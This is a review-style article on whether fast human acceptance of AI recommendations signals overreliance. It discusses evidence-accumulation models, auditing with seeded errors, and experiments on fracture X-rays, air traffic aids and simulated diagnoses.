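An accident in the drop-out experiment shows that people may skip an AI's explanation when they agree with its answer. In one of the explanations, the researchers had hidden an instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The instruction was in the easiest case of the set, which every participant had already answered correctly, and the AI agreed with them, so they had no need of an explanation. The researchers at first thought that almost nobody had taken the task seriously, but participants did about as well across the whole task as people whom the researchers had watched in a laboratory. Hospitals that put warnings in their software's explanations should be concerned by this result, since clinicians who agree with the software may never read the warnings.

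Agreement is also dangerous when the reviewer and the software make the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) calls this false confirmation and tests for it among pathologists who first estimated the percentage of tumour themselves and then saw an AI's estimate. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, advice that repeated a pathologist's error reinforced it. Studies that count reliance only where the person and the machine first disagreed will miss these cases of overreliance. So even when a reviewer accepts advice quickly because it matches their initial judgment, the acceptance may not be safe.

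### Why experts can be both fast and right

An experienced radiologist has seen enough fractures to know where a wrist usually breaks, and can recognise a fracture without inspecting each bone or working through the alternatives. Evidence-accumulation models represent this skill as a higher accumulation rate, so the radiologist can require as much evidence as a beginner and still finish sooner.

Eye-tracking evidence supports this account. In *Tracing Visual Expertise in ECG Interpretation*, a pilot study of how doctors read electrical recordings of the heart, experts were both faster and more accurate than residents, who are doctors in specialist training. The less experienced readers spread their gaze widely and spent much of it on parts of the recording that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. Some of a beginner's extra time is therefore spent searching rather than taking extra care.

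Cortese, Hruska and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns*, compared ten gastroenterologists with ten second-year medical students on 16 written cases. Participants had 80 seconds to read each case and then up to 20 seconds to choose among four diagnoses, so the recorded time left out most of the reading. The specialists were faster and more accurate, especially on the easy cases. Their times also differed more between easy and hard cases than the students' did. With only ten people in each group, the estimates are rough, but this difference between easy and hard cases is useful for auditing, because someone who approves everything unread has no reason to slow down on the hard ones.

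Ranking reviewers by speed would therefore put some of the best next to the worst. The same overlap would make it hard to interpret a comparison of senior and junior doctors' times on pop-up warnings.

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, asked 117 residents in internal medicine to diagnose eight written cases each. The residents took 115 seconds on average when they were right and 129 when they were wrong. This compares each resident with themselves, so the gap can't come from better doctors being faster, as it could in a comparison of experts with beginners. The residents also rated the cases they got right as less complex, which suggests that they were faster and more accurate on those cases because the cases were easier.

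The same experiment also gives a reason not to treat speed as reassuring. Staal and colleagues tried to mislead the residents by first showing them similar-looking cases with a different diagnosis. This mostly failed, but when residents did wrongly give the diagnosis they had recently seen, they took 115 seconds, the same as for correct answers. Other errors took 136 seconds. Only 28 residents contributed to the 115-second figure for errors, and the difference between the two kinds of error was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, decision time would not reveal the errors most like overreliance, in which a doctor adopts an answer suggested by someone else.

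None of these doctors was reviewing a machine's recommendation, and being good at diagnosis may not make someone good at spotting bad advice. The sleep technologists in *World of ScoreCraft* did review AI suggestions, including wrong ones. They spent considerably longer on the wrong ones for recordings that patients had set up themselves than for the conventional recordings they knew well. The researchers concluded that familiarity let them dismiss the errors quickly. On the unfamiliar recordings, however, technologists handled wrong suggestions faster when they came from a human than from the AI, and the researchers attributed this to deference. They interpreted speed as skill in the first comparison and as deference in the second. Either interpretation may be correct, but only a count of how many wrong suggestions the technologists rejected could support it.

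### How much one fast acceptance proves

A calculation shows how far these explanations weaken the evidence from speed. Suppose 20% of a hospital's reviewers are rubber-stampers, who accept every recommendation within five seconds. The rest are careful, and answer within five seconds on 95% of easy cases and 5% of hard ones. Suppose also that 80% of cases are easy. For simplicity, assume that the recommendations are right and that careful reviewers end up accepting them.

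Careful reviewers then accept within five seconds on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of all cases. The probability that a reviewer who has just made one fast acceptance is a rubber-stamper is

P = r / (r + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of reviewers who are rubber-stampers and f is the share of such cases that careful reviewers accept fast. With r at 20% and f at 77%, P is about 25%. The auditor started at 20% and has learned very little.

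| What the auditor knows about the case | f | Probability of a rubber-stamper |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 25% |
| It was easy | 95% | 21% |
| It was hard | 5% | 83% |
| It was hard, and careful reviewers here are skilled enough to answer 30% of hard cases fast | 30% | 45% |

Accepting a label in five seconds can be almost no evidence of reliance or strong evidence of it, depending on how hard the case was. In the last row, skill lowers the probability from 83% to 45%. Agreement also lowers it, because if careful reviewers form their own opinion of an X-ray before the label appears, they will accept more labels quickly, and f will rise.

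The result also depends on how common rubber-stampers are. If they make up 5% of reviewers instead of 20%, a fast acceptance on a hard case raises the probability to only 51%.

An auditor gains more from finding out which cases were hard than from timing a larger number of them. Ten fast acceptances in a row, on cases drawn at random, would raise the probability from 20% to about 77%, provided that each case is independent of the others. The increase is this large only because ten random cases usually include a couple of hard ones. If all ten were easy, the probability would be 29%. Two fast acceptances on cases known to be hard would raise it to 99%.

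### Controlling for difficulty, pace and agreement

The simplest way to hold difficulty constant is to compare reviewers on the same case. If an X-ray usually takes clinicians 20 seconds and one clinician took 3, the case was probably not easy. That clinician may simply be quick, so the comparison also has to allow for personal pace:

relative time = observed time / (usual time for the case × reviewer's usual pace)

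If this clinician usually takes half as long as colleagues, the expected time is 20 × 0.5 = 10 seconds. The actual time was 3 seconds, so the relative time is 3/10, or 0.3. Something other than the case and the clinician's usual speed made this acceptance fast.

Dividing by a clinician's usual pace only works if that pace comes from unaided work. A clinician who accepts every label in 3 seconds, where colleagues take 20, has a pace of 0.15 with the software on. Dividing by that pace gives a relative time of 1, which looks normal. Times from cases the clinician read without a recommendation would reveal the change in pace.

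The breast-screening study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* had no such baseline. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. The tag may have led them to look less closely, or the software may have tagged the easiest images, which they would have read quickly anyway. The researchers could not measure reading times in the group that worked without AI, so they can't separate the two explanations.

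Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, did collect unaided times, though on a much simpler task. In the first of two experiments, 36 students judged whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. Some shapes were easy and others were hard. Each student worked without help in one session, with suggestions that were right 82% of the time in another, and with suggestions that were right half the time in a third. The researchers compared speeds using a ratio called the capacity coefficient:

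C(t) = ln F_unaided(t) / ln F_aided(t)

where F(t) is the share of answers that a person has given by time t. If a student has given 40% of the unaided answers and 60% of the aided ones by a certain moment, the ratio is ln 0.4 / ln 0.6, or about 1.8. A value above 1 means that the person is faster with help, and a value below 1 means that they are slower.

Overall, correct suggestions did not change how quickly the students responded, but wrong suggestions on easy shapes slowed them. With the more reliable aid, students took about 50 milliseconds longer after a wrong suggestion than after a right one when the shape was easy, and about 77 milliseconds longer when it was hard. Conflict should produce this kind of delay, which indicates that the students were looking at the shapes as well as the suggestions.

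However, the averages leave out four students. The researchers excluded them because they were right less than half the time on hard shapes when the more reliable aid was wrong, and took this as a sign that they weren't engaging with the task. That may be true, but these students also followed bad advice most often, so an auditor would want to know how fast they were.

Even with unaided times for comparison, some cases remain unclear. A clinician may speed up because the software has pointed to the right part of the image, which saves time without making the check worse. Researchers also can't control for difficulty completely because, as Konovalov and Krajbich point out, the same person can find the same question harder on one occasion than on another.

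Seeded errors avoid much of this trouble because they test directly what a reviewer accepts, so it need not be inferred from decision time. Suppose 20% of reviewers are rubber-stampers who accept every seeded error, while the rest are careful and accept 20% of them. A reviewer who accepts one seeded error then has a 56% probability of being a rubber-stamper, and one who accepts two has an 86% probability. Rejecting even one shows that a reviewer does not accept everything, which a fast acceptance of a correct recommendation cannot show.

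The errors have to resemble the software's real mistakes. A reviewer who only glances at each case will catch errors that are too obvious, and even careful reviewers will miss ones that are too subtle. The errors should appear among easy and hard cases, and some should match the mistakes that reviewers tend to make on their own, because otherwise the test won't detect false confirmation.

Planted errors also make decision times more useful, because they create the conflict that Pennycook and colleagues' argument requires. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, an eye-tracking experiment, residents diagnosed cases that came with a suggested diagnosis, and they spent longer when the suggestion was wrong. But their times did not differ significantly between cases they got right and cases they got wrong, and wrong suggestions slowed them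 about as much in both. Slowing down therefore did not guarantee a correct diagnosis, so an audit that plants errors has to record answers as well as times.

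## The view that time must be read together with the choices made

Since the 1960s, psychologists have used evidence-accumulation models to predict which answer a person gives and how long they take. People who think decision time means little on its own use these models to study the speed and accuracy of many decisions together. A person might accept advice in three seconds because the case is clear, because they need little evidence to decide, or because they habitually agree, and each of these causes leads to different mistakes.

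### Building the model

Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, proposed a model called the linear ballistic accumulator. Applied to a clinician who is deciding whether to accept a "fractured" label, it has two running totals of evidence, one for accepting and one for rejecting. Each total grows at a steady rate, and the first to reach a threshold determines the answer. The time taken is

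time = t₀ + (b − k) / v

where b is the threshold, k is the amount of evidence the winning total started with, v is its accumulation rate and t₀ is the non-decision time, which covers taking in the image and pressing the button. The fraction is a distance divided by a speed.

Suppose the threshold is 10 units, both totals start at 2 and the non-decision time is half a second. The X-ray shows a fairly clear fracture, so evidence for accepting grows by 4 units a second and evidence for rejecting by only 2. Each total must grow by 8 units to reach the threshold, which takes 2 seconds for accepting and would take 4 for rejecting. The clinician therefore accepts after 2.5 seconds, including the non-decision time. The 2 seconds of accumulation correspond to deliberation time, but the formula does not account for interruptions such as a phone call.

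If the starting totals and accumulation rates were fixed, a person would always give the same answer to the same case. Brown and Heathcote therefore let both vary at random from one decision to the next. Each total can start anywhere between zero and a maximum, and each rate varies around its own average. People make errors when the wrong total happens to start high or grow unusually fast. A high threshold makes errors from a poor start less likely, because the faster total usually catches up over a longer race. With a low threshold, the random starting points often determine the answer. Most earlier models also had the evidence fluctuate from moment to moment within a single decision. Brown and Heathcote left that out and could still account for data from five published experiments.

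To fit such a model, researchers look for the values that best reproduce a person's answers and the whole spread of their times, including the long tail. Evidence has no natural unit. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) explain in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* that researchers can usually multiply several of these values by the same number without changing the predictions, so they must fix one in advance. A threshold of 4 in one experiment is therefore not necessarily higher than a threshold of 3 in another.

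### Three ways to be fast

Under the formula, a person can finish sooner because of a higher accumulation rate, a lower threshold or a head start. The table below shows how each would affect a reviewer's answers.

In the ordinary case, each total starts at random between 0 and 6 units and has to reach 10. Evidence for the right answer grows by 4 units a second and evidence for the wrong one by 2. In the clear case, those rates are 8 and 1. The hasty and biased reviewers both see ordinary cases. The hasty reviewer stops at 6 units instead of 10, while the biased reviewer needs 3 units less than usual to accept and 3 more to reject. All times include half a second of non-decision time. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rates do not vary from case to case.

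| | Right labels accepted | Average time to accept them | Wrong labels accepted | Average time to accept them | Average time to reject wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 97% | 2.2 s | 3% | 2.7 s | 2.2 s |
| Clear case | 100% | 1.4 s | 0% | – | 1.4 s |
| Low threshold | 75% | 1.2 s | 25% | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| Bias towards accepting | 100% | 1.5 s | 67% | 2.0 s | 2.8 s |

An auditor who timed only acceptances of right labels would see averages of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.5 seconds in the last three rows, and could not use those times to tell a competent reviewer with an easy case from one who accepts two-thirds of the wrong labels. The rest of the table shows the difference. When the case is clear, the reviewer is fast and correct whether the label is right or wrong. The hasty reviewer quickly rejects a quarter of the right labels and quickly accepts a quarter of the wrong ones.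 The biased reviewer errs only by accepting wrong labels, accepts them faster than they reject them, and takes longer to reject one than an unbiased reviewer would.

Those slow rejections depend on how the modeller represents the bias. Here, the biased reviewer needs less evidence to accept and more to reject. If the reviewer needed 3 units less to accept but the usual amount to reject, they would reject wrong labels in 2.1 seconds on average, slightly faster than the unbiased reviewer. They would accept the label before a slower rejection could occur, so only the quick rejections would be measured.

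The table leaves out a reviewer who accepts every label without looking, because that reviewer is not accumulating evidence about the case. *An expert guide to planning experimental tasks for evidence accumulation modelling*, by Boag, Innes and colleagues, lists the absence of guessing and similar behaviour among the assumptions of standard models. Fitting such a model to this reviewer's decisions would still produce estimates, probably including a very strong bias towards accepting. But they would be a poor guide to what the reviewer was doing, because the lack of rejections is as much of an obstacle here as it was for Krajbich and colleagues.

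### X-rays labelled by "AI" and by people

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, applied the linear ballistic accumulator to a task much like the fracture example. They wanted to know why people sometimes hesitate over advice from an algorithm. The hesitation could come from a slower accumulation of evidence, a weaker inclination to agree or a higher threshold.

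The researchers recruited non-clinicians online and analysed data from 46 of them in each of two experiments. Participants saw X-rays of hands, arms, legs and feet, 98 with a fracture and 98 without. Because they were not experts, the researchers chose the fractures that raters had judged easiest to see. Above each X-ray was a label such as "AI: Fractured", and participants pressed one key to agree and another to disagree. They saw the full set twice, once with advice supposedly from an AI and once with advice supposedly from people, described as "other participants" in Experiment 1 and "trained radiologists" in Experiment 2. The advice was right about 65% of the time in Experiment 1 and 60% in Experiment 2. Participants who took too long saw a message urging them to hurry, and its timing varied so that they could not learn a deadline.

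| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time taken over AI advice | 90 ms | 47 ms |
| Right advice accepted | 82% | 84% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 26% | 22% |

In Experiment 1, participants took 90 milliseconds longer over AI advice than over human advice, with no detectable difference in how often they accepted it. Under the trust measure that Kohn and colleagues describe, the extra time would count as distrust. In Experiment 2, acceptance differed in one situation. When the X-ray showed no fracture and the advice was right, participants agreed with the radiologists 92% of the time and with the AI 88%.

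To find the source of the delay, van Maanen and colleagues fitted eight versions of the model and compared them using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra flexibility. In the version that did best in Experiment 1, the accumulation rates were the same for AI and human advice, but the distance to the threshold (b − k in the formula) was longer for AI advice. The probability that it was longer was 99% for accepting right advice and 82% to 94% for the other combinations of answer and advice. The researchers concluded that people were more cautious with an algorithm and wanted more evidence before accepting or rejecting its advice.

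The published estimates allow a rough check. When participants accepted right advice in Experiment 1, the average distance was 3.90 for AI advice and 3.51 for human advice, and the accumulation rate was 4.01 for both. The predicted delay is therefore

(3.90 − 3.51) / 4.01 ≈ 0.097 seconds

or 97 milliseconds, close to the observed 90. The same calculation for Experiment 2, where the best version allowed slightly different rates for the two advisers, is

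4.37 / 4.64 − 4.18 / 4.70 ≈ 0.052 seconds

compared with an observed 47 milliseconds. About four-fifths of that predicted delay comes from the longer distance and the rest from a marginally lower rate.

This shortcut covers only one kind of answer, accepting right advice, while the observed delays average over every kind. Repeating the Experiment 1 calculation for correct rejections of wrong advice gives only 35 milliseconds. The shortcut also divides one average by another, although both quantities vary from decision to decision, and it leaves out the race, in which a slow acceptance may lose to a rejection. It also leaves out the uncertainty in the estimates. The plausible ranges for the distance overlap, running from 3.48 to 4.32 for AI advice and from 3.09 to 3.93 for human advice.

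Experiment 2 also gives weaker evidence of greater caution than the researchers suggest by calling it a replication. The probabilities that the distance was longer for AI advice were 82% for accepting right advice, 70% for accepting wrong advice and 83% for rejecting wrong advice. For rejecting right advice the probability was 31%, which slightly favors a shorter distance. Both experiments clearly show the delay, but only the first gives strong reason to attribute it to a higher threshold.

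Even in Experiment 1, the estimates seem to reflect more than caution. A person who only wanted more evidence would need about the same extra amount for either answer. When the advice was right, AI labels added 0.39 to the distance for accepting it but only 0.15 to the distance for rejecting it. That would fit a slightly weaker inclination to agree with an AI, on top of greater caution. Van Maanen and colleagues saw no sign of such a difference, and the estimates are too uncertain to establish one.

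### How strong was the bias towards agreeing?

Van Maanen and colleagues found a second effect that matters more for overreliance. Participants seemed to need less evidence to agree with advice than to disagree with it, whether the advice came from an AI or a human. The researchers estimated that this bias was 5 to 30 times as large as the difference between AI and human advice, depending on the experiment and on whether the advice was right.

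The published estimates support a large bias only when the advice was wrong. These are the distances for human advice:

| | To accept | To reject |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, right advice | 3.51 | 3.68 |
| Experiment 1, wrong advice | 2.58 | 4.43 |
| Experiment 2, right advice | 4.18 | 3.13 |
| Experiment 2, wrong advice | 2.90 | 4.23 |

In Experiment 1, when the advice was wrong, the distances for accepting and rejecting it differed by 1.85, while switching from human to AI advice changed them by only 0.26 and 0.14. When the advice was right, the two distances differed by 0.17, less than half the 0.39 that AI advice added to the distance for accepting. In Experiment 2, the difference for right advice was reversed, so participants apparently needed more evidence to agree than to disagree.

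A starting-point bias should not depend on whether the advice is right, because people have it before they look at the case. In their 2026 guide, Strickland and colleagues keep thresholds the same for every type of case because, they argue, it would be circular for people to adjust how much evidence they need according to the answer they are still trying to find. Van Maanen and colleagues allowed the distances to depend on whether the advice was right, and the versions without this freedom fitted the data worse. The difference they found between right and wrong advice therefore cannot have been a preference that participants held before they looked at the case.

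Averaging the distances for right and wrong advice gives a crude estimate of the part that could have existed beforehand. In Experiment 1, the averages are about 3.0 for accepting human advice and 4.1 for rejecting it, which shows a clear inclination to agree. In Experiment 2, where the advice came from supposed radiologists, they are 3.5 and 3.7, which shows little bias of this kind. That is surprising if people defer to expertise.

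Some bias towards agreeing with advice is sensible. As van Maanen and colleagues point out, the advice was right more often than not, so participants had reason to expect to agree. Similarly, a clinician whose fracture software rarely flags an image wrongly could reasonably start much closer to accepting its flags. That clinician would decide quickly and accept more false flags, even while looking at every image. Whether the hospital should object depends on how much harm a false flag does, which no model of decision times includes.

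### Advice as a source of evidence

In these X-ray experiments, advice could change how much evidence people needed. Advice could also act as evidence itself, and Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues modelled it that way in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, which used a simulation of air traffic control. The 24 participants were students and volunteers, not working controllers. They watched two aircraft approach a crossing point and had up to eight seconds to decide whether the aircraft would pass too close to each other. Each participant made 2,400 decisions over two days, half unaided and half with an automated aid that was right 90% of the time.

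The researchers distinguished two ways advice could change the rate at which evidence accumulates. In excitation, advice speeds up accumulation for the answer it recommends. In inhibition, it slows accumulation for the opposite answer.

rate for the recommended answer = unaided rate + E

rate for the opposite answer = unaided rate − I

where E is excitation and I is inhibition. The difference matters for overreliance. If E is large enough, the advice alone can carry the total for accepting to its threshold, even if the person takes nothing from the aircraft on the screen. Inhibition cannot do this, because slowing one total does not make the other grow. A person who uses advice only to inhibit still has to find evidence in the case before answering.

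| | With the aid | Unaided, on matching cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the aid was right | 94% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the aid was wrong | 73% | 89% |
| Time for correct answers when the aid was right | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Time for correct answers when the aid was wrong | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Good advice made participants more accurate but not faster. Bad advice made them accept an error 27% of the time and added almost half a second to the decisions in which they correctly rejected it.

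Strickland and colleagues found that inhibition accounted for most of this. Their estimates of inhibition were 10 to 13 times as large as the uncertainty around them, while their estimates of excitation were only 2 to 3 times as large. Thresholds barely changed. The researchers also tested whether participants read the advice first and started out favoring its answer, but found no support for this.

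The earlier example shows how inhibition leads to these results. If advice subtracts 1 unit a second from the answer it opposes, a reviewer with ordinary cases accepts essentially all right labels instead of 97%, still in about 2.2 seconds. The reviewer also accepts 15% of wrong labels instead of 3%, and takes 2.7 seconds to reject one instead of 2.2. The biased reviewer in the table was also slow to reject wrong labels, but accepted right ones much faster than usual. So if advice slows rejections without speeding up acceptances, inhibition is the better explanation. If it does both, a starting-point bias is more likely, although strong excitation would also speed up acceptances.

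That comparison could help where there are too few decisions to fit a full model. Strickland and colleagues suggest looking there for a simpler sign of inhibition, in which correct advice raises accuracy and wrong advice lowers it and slows people down. In the worked example, a starting-point bias produces the same pattern, so an auditor would also need to know whether people accepted advice faster than they decided unaided.

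Participants who gained the most accuracy from right advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79), so people who used the aid more did so whether it was right or wrong. But across participants, stronger inhibition went with larger gains from right advice, and stronger excitation went with larger losses from wrong advice. If that holds elsewhere, a reviewer's risk depends less on how much they use the advice than on whether the advice alone can push them towards an answer.

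Participants in the experiment had reason to be careful. Wrongly accepting the aid's advice cost them nine times as much of their bonus as wrongly rejecting it. They knew that accepting bad advice would cost more, but not exactly how much more. The aid was also no more accurate than the participants, who were right 89% of the time without it.

*Automated decision aids* (2023) gave participants the same kind of air traffic task with an aid that was right either 75% or 95% of the time. They treated the less reliable aid mainly as an adviser, but accumulated evidence directly from the more reliable aid's advice. Participants who did this more also reported more trust in the aid. Of these models, this one comes closest to the claim that quick acceptance shows uncritical reliance, because the advice itself drives people towards accepting. It also links reliance to trust without inferring either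 from speed alone. But the result is a matter of degree, and it does not show that people stopped looking at the aircraft.

Small changes in the task can also change the estimates. In their 2026 guide, Strickland and colleagues reanalysed an air traffic experiment in which participants sometimes also had to watch for particular call signs. With this extra task, there was strong evidence of inhibition from the advice and no sign of excitation. When participants only had to judge the aircraft, one statistical test favoured inhibition, but by another the data were about equally compatible with inhibition and no inhibition. Removing both mechanisms made the model fit much worse, so the advice clearly affected accumulation, but it is less certain how much of that effect was inhibition.

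### Why the experiments disagree

van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, reached a different conclusion about how advice works. Seventy-four people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human. The advice was right 60% or 80% of the time, and participants had either enough time or too little. Van Rossum found that advice mainly shifted the starting point. The bias towards agreeing was stronger when the advice was good and when time was short. With poor AI advice and enough time, participants started out inclined to disagree, which they did not do with poor human advice.

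The thesis used a diffusion model, which has a single total, rather than two, that moves up or down between two thresholds, one for each answer. A person who starts closer to one answer is further from the other, so a bias towards accepting makes acceptances faster and rejections slower, as in the earlier table. A diffusion model cannot separate excitation from inhibition, because any evidence for accepting is also evidence against rejecting. An effect that looks like inhibition in a race between two totals would appear in a diffusion model as a change in the rate at which the single total moves.

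That does not explain why van Rossum found a shift in the starting point, since a diffusion model can also represent advice as a change in the rate. The shift may be due to the task. People can read a short piece of advice before they have made much sense of an unfamiliar pattern, so they would already lean towards agreeing when they begin to judge it. Two aircraft on converging paths may be easier to take in at the same time as the advice. None of the experiments tested this explanation, and the thesis and the air traffic experiment used different models as well as different tasks.

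*A race to belief* (2025) found the effect mainly in the accumulation rate. Participants chose between an AI and a human in 30 situations, some about knowledge and others about social matters. Evidence accumulated towards the AI in the knowledge situations and towards the human in the social ones, while the starting point was almost exactly halfway between them in both types. But choosing whom to believe is a different decision from accepting a particular recommendation. Someone may think an AI is the better source on factual questions and still check what it recommends.

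Some of the disagreement arises because the findings come from different comparisons. Van Maanen and colleagues' finding about caution comes from comparing AI advice with human advice, and the finding about inhibition comes from comparing advice with no advice. People could be more cautious with an algorithm than with a person and still use both kinds of advice to inhibit the opposite answer. The two results on starting points are harder to reconcile, because Strickland and colleagues looked for a head start from advice and found none, whereas van Rossum found that it was the main effect. A hospital therefore cannot assume which of these effects advice has on its clinicians, and would have to fit the model to their own decisions.

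### What the models require

A standard evidence-accumulation model would be difficult to apply to many clinical decisions. Boag and colleagues explain that such a model applies to a single uninterrupted decision that ends in a single response. Evidence must arrive at a constant average rate, and the person's threshold for responding must not change. A glance at an X-ray may come close to meeting these conditions. But a clinician who reads the notes, compares an older film, asks a colleague and then returns to the label has made several smaller decisions, with evidence arriving at a different rate in each. A clinician may also lower the threshold as the queue grows. Researchers have extended the model to cover some of these situations, but each extension has its own assumptions and data requirements.

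The experiments stayed within these limits. The decisions about aircraft took around two seconds, and the estimates for the X-ray task imply that accepting a label took about one. In decisions that short, a single accumulation of evidence could plausibly take up most of the recorded time. In a five-minute review, people spend much of the time reading and searching, which the standard model either counts as non-decision time or wrongly treats as slow accumulation. These experiments do not show that a threshold estimated from one-second decisions predicts how carefully the same person would review a patient's file.

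Performance also has to stay stable over the decisions that researchers analyse together. People speed up with practice, as the participants in the air traffic task did between their first and second days. Strickland and colleagues therefore estimated separate thresholds for each day. With hospital records, an analyst would have to decide where to divide the data, and each division would leave fewer decisions to analyse in each part.

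According to Boag and colleagues, race and diffusion models often lead to the same conclusions when researchers fit them to the same data, and their main quantities have similar interpretations. This makes the choice of model less of a concern for thresholds and accumulation rates in general, but it still matters for distinctions that only one of the models can represent, such as the one between excitation and inhibition.

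The largest practical obstacle is getting enough decisions from each person. Strickland and colleagues note that reliable estimates depend more on how many decisions each person makes than on how many people take part. Van Maanen and colleagues managed with 392 decisions per person, partly by assuming that participants resembled one another and estimating the group's values along with each individual's. This approach works for questions about people in general, such as whether they hesitate over AI advice, but it is less suitable for judging one clinician, because it would pull the estimates for that clinician towards those of colleagues.

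Different kinds of fast decisions are hard to tell apart without data on wrong recommendations, which are the scarcest data. Each participant in the air traffic experiment saw 120 wrong recommendations. With fracture software that is wrong in about 6% of its flags, a clinician would have to review 2,000 flagged X-rays to see that many errors, and someone would have to establish the correct diagnosis for every X-ray.

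## Whether slower decisions make better use of advice

If a fast answer means that someone skipped checking the advice, people should be better at telling right advice from wrong when they take longer. Researchers can test this without fitting a model, provided they know which recommendations were wrong. They have to look at responses to both right and wrong advice, because someone who takes longer may only become less likely to accept any advice. Suppose a hurried clinician accepts 90% of right labels and 60% of wrong ones, and after slowing down accepts 70% and 40%. Overreliance has fallen by a third, but underreliance has tripled. The gap between the two acceptance rates is still 30 percentage points, so the clinician trusts the software less but is no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

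### Longer decisions and people's own answers

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, studied both correct and incorrect advice. Participants looked at pictures of "Blockies", computer-generated creatures built from eight blocks, and decided whether each had an invented bone disease, defined as having at least two symptoms from a list. Each participant judged 40 pictures alone, then judged the same 40 in a different order with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI was right about 28 of them and wrong about 12. Johnson analysed the answers of 52 people, after excluding seven for low engagement and one for corrupted data.

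For the timing analysis, Johnson kept only the pictures on which a participant's unaided diagnosis had differed from the AI's. There were two possible diagnoses, so one of them had to be right. The results are given as odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), with time measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the times varied. Among participants with low stakes, those who had been right had about three times the odds of keeping their answer for each extra standard deviation of time they took (an odds ratio of 3.09). When the AI had been right, participants who took longer had lower odds of switching to its answer (an odds ratio of 0.58). In both situations, people who took longer were more likely to keep their original diagnosis.

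When people took longer to decide, they may still have been slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. On the model's logarithmic scale, each extra standard deviation of time was associated with a fall of 1.13 in the tendency to accept wrong advice, but only 0.55 for right advice. These estimates are rough, with plausible ranges of 0.03 to 1.95 for wrong advice and 0.13 to 1.00 for right advice, so the two falls could easily have been equal.

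Participants also chose their own pace, so the extra time may have resulted from their decision instead of causing it. Someone who is about to overrule the AI may well look at the picture again first. Because the initial judgments came from an earlier round, a participant who guessed both times could change answers without paying attention to the AI, and Johnson's method would count that as following its advice.

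### Extra time when the stakes are higher

Johnson told 24 of the participants that the disease was mild and that they would earn a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if they got fewer than 75% of the diagnoses right. The other 28 read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and saw a warning on the screen. They were promised a £4.50 bonus, which would shrink if they got fewer than 90% right. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

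Johnson expected the second group to be slower and to overrely less. They were slower with the AI's help, but they overrelied more. Both differences are uncertain. The reported effect size for overreliance corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Johnson also calls the difference in time significant, but with groups this small, the reported effect size of 0.44 would normally give a p-value of about 0.12. It's also unclear whether the second group felt the higher stakes, since both groups gave the importance of the diagnoses a median rating of 5 out of 5.

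According to Johnson's abstract, participants under raised stakes were "increasingly deferring to incorrect AI advice as decision time increased". The model's estimates do not show this. The effect of time on keeping a right answer under raised stakes is the effect under low stakes plus the adjustment for raised stakes:

ln 3.09 − 1.13 = 1.13 − 1.13 = 0

The benefit of taking longer disappeared. The effect was zero, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1, so slower participants were as likely as faster ones to defer to wrong advice.

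The table converts the estimates into percentages. It assumes that, at an average decision time, the low-stakes group accepted right and wrong advice at its median rates, 61% and 58%. The other figures are calculated from the model's estimates. All the figures cover only pictures on which the person and the AI had disagreed, so they are much worse than the rates for all 40 pictures.

| Decision time | Low stakes: right advice accepted | Low stakes: wrong advice accepted | Raised stakes: right advice accepted | Raised stakes: wrong advice accepted |
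|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 73% | 81% | 72% | 74% |
| Average | 61% | 58% | 68% | 74% |
| One standard deviation above average | 47% | 31% | 64% | 74% |

Johnson's wording would be accurate as a comparison between the groups. The raised-stakes group accepted far more wrong advice than the low-stakes group among slow decisions, and slightly less among fast ones. But that contrast comes from the low-stakes group, whose acceptance of wrong advice fell steeply as decisions took longer. The adjustment of −1.13 is also uncertain, with a plausible range of −2.03 to −0.25. A true reversal is therefore possible, but the estimates provide no evidence for one.

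A second study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also raised the stakes for some participants. This changed the effect of AI advice on accuracy by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. That result is consistent with a modest effect in either direction, and accuracy is a broader measure than overreliance, so the study is only weak evidence against Johnson's finding.

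### People who are slower overall

The 2024 experiments on alien medicines found almost no correlation between a person's speed and overreliance, but a later experiment found a clear difference. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues gave similar puzzles to 147 people working against a timer. During the first ten minutes, every fourth puzzle came with a deliberate error. The researchers then split participants in half by how often they had accepted wrong or second-best advice.

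In the second ten minutes, some participants saw the AI's advice at the start of every puzzle. Among them, the overreliers took 25.8 seconds per puzzle and the others took 46.1. The slower group also made better use of the advice, scoring 8 percentage points higher than the AI would have alone, while the overreliers scored 3 points lower. Across the whole experiment, overreliers said they had put in less effort. This is good evidence for the first view, at least as a claim about people, although it comes from only about two dozen people in each group. It doesn't show that the overreliers would have done better if they had slowed down, since they may also have been worse at the puzzles.

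Even here, decision time did little to identify the overreliers. The researchers could sort people into the two halves with 92% accuracy from their answers to two seeded errors, and adding their average decision time did not change that figure. The 92% overstates how well the seeded errors predict overreliance if, as the methods suggest, those two answers also counted towards the score that the researchers were trying to predict. But an auditor who has seeded errors would still gain nothing from timing people in this task.

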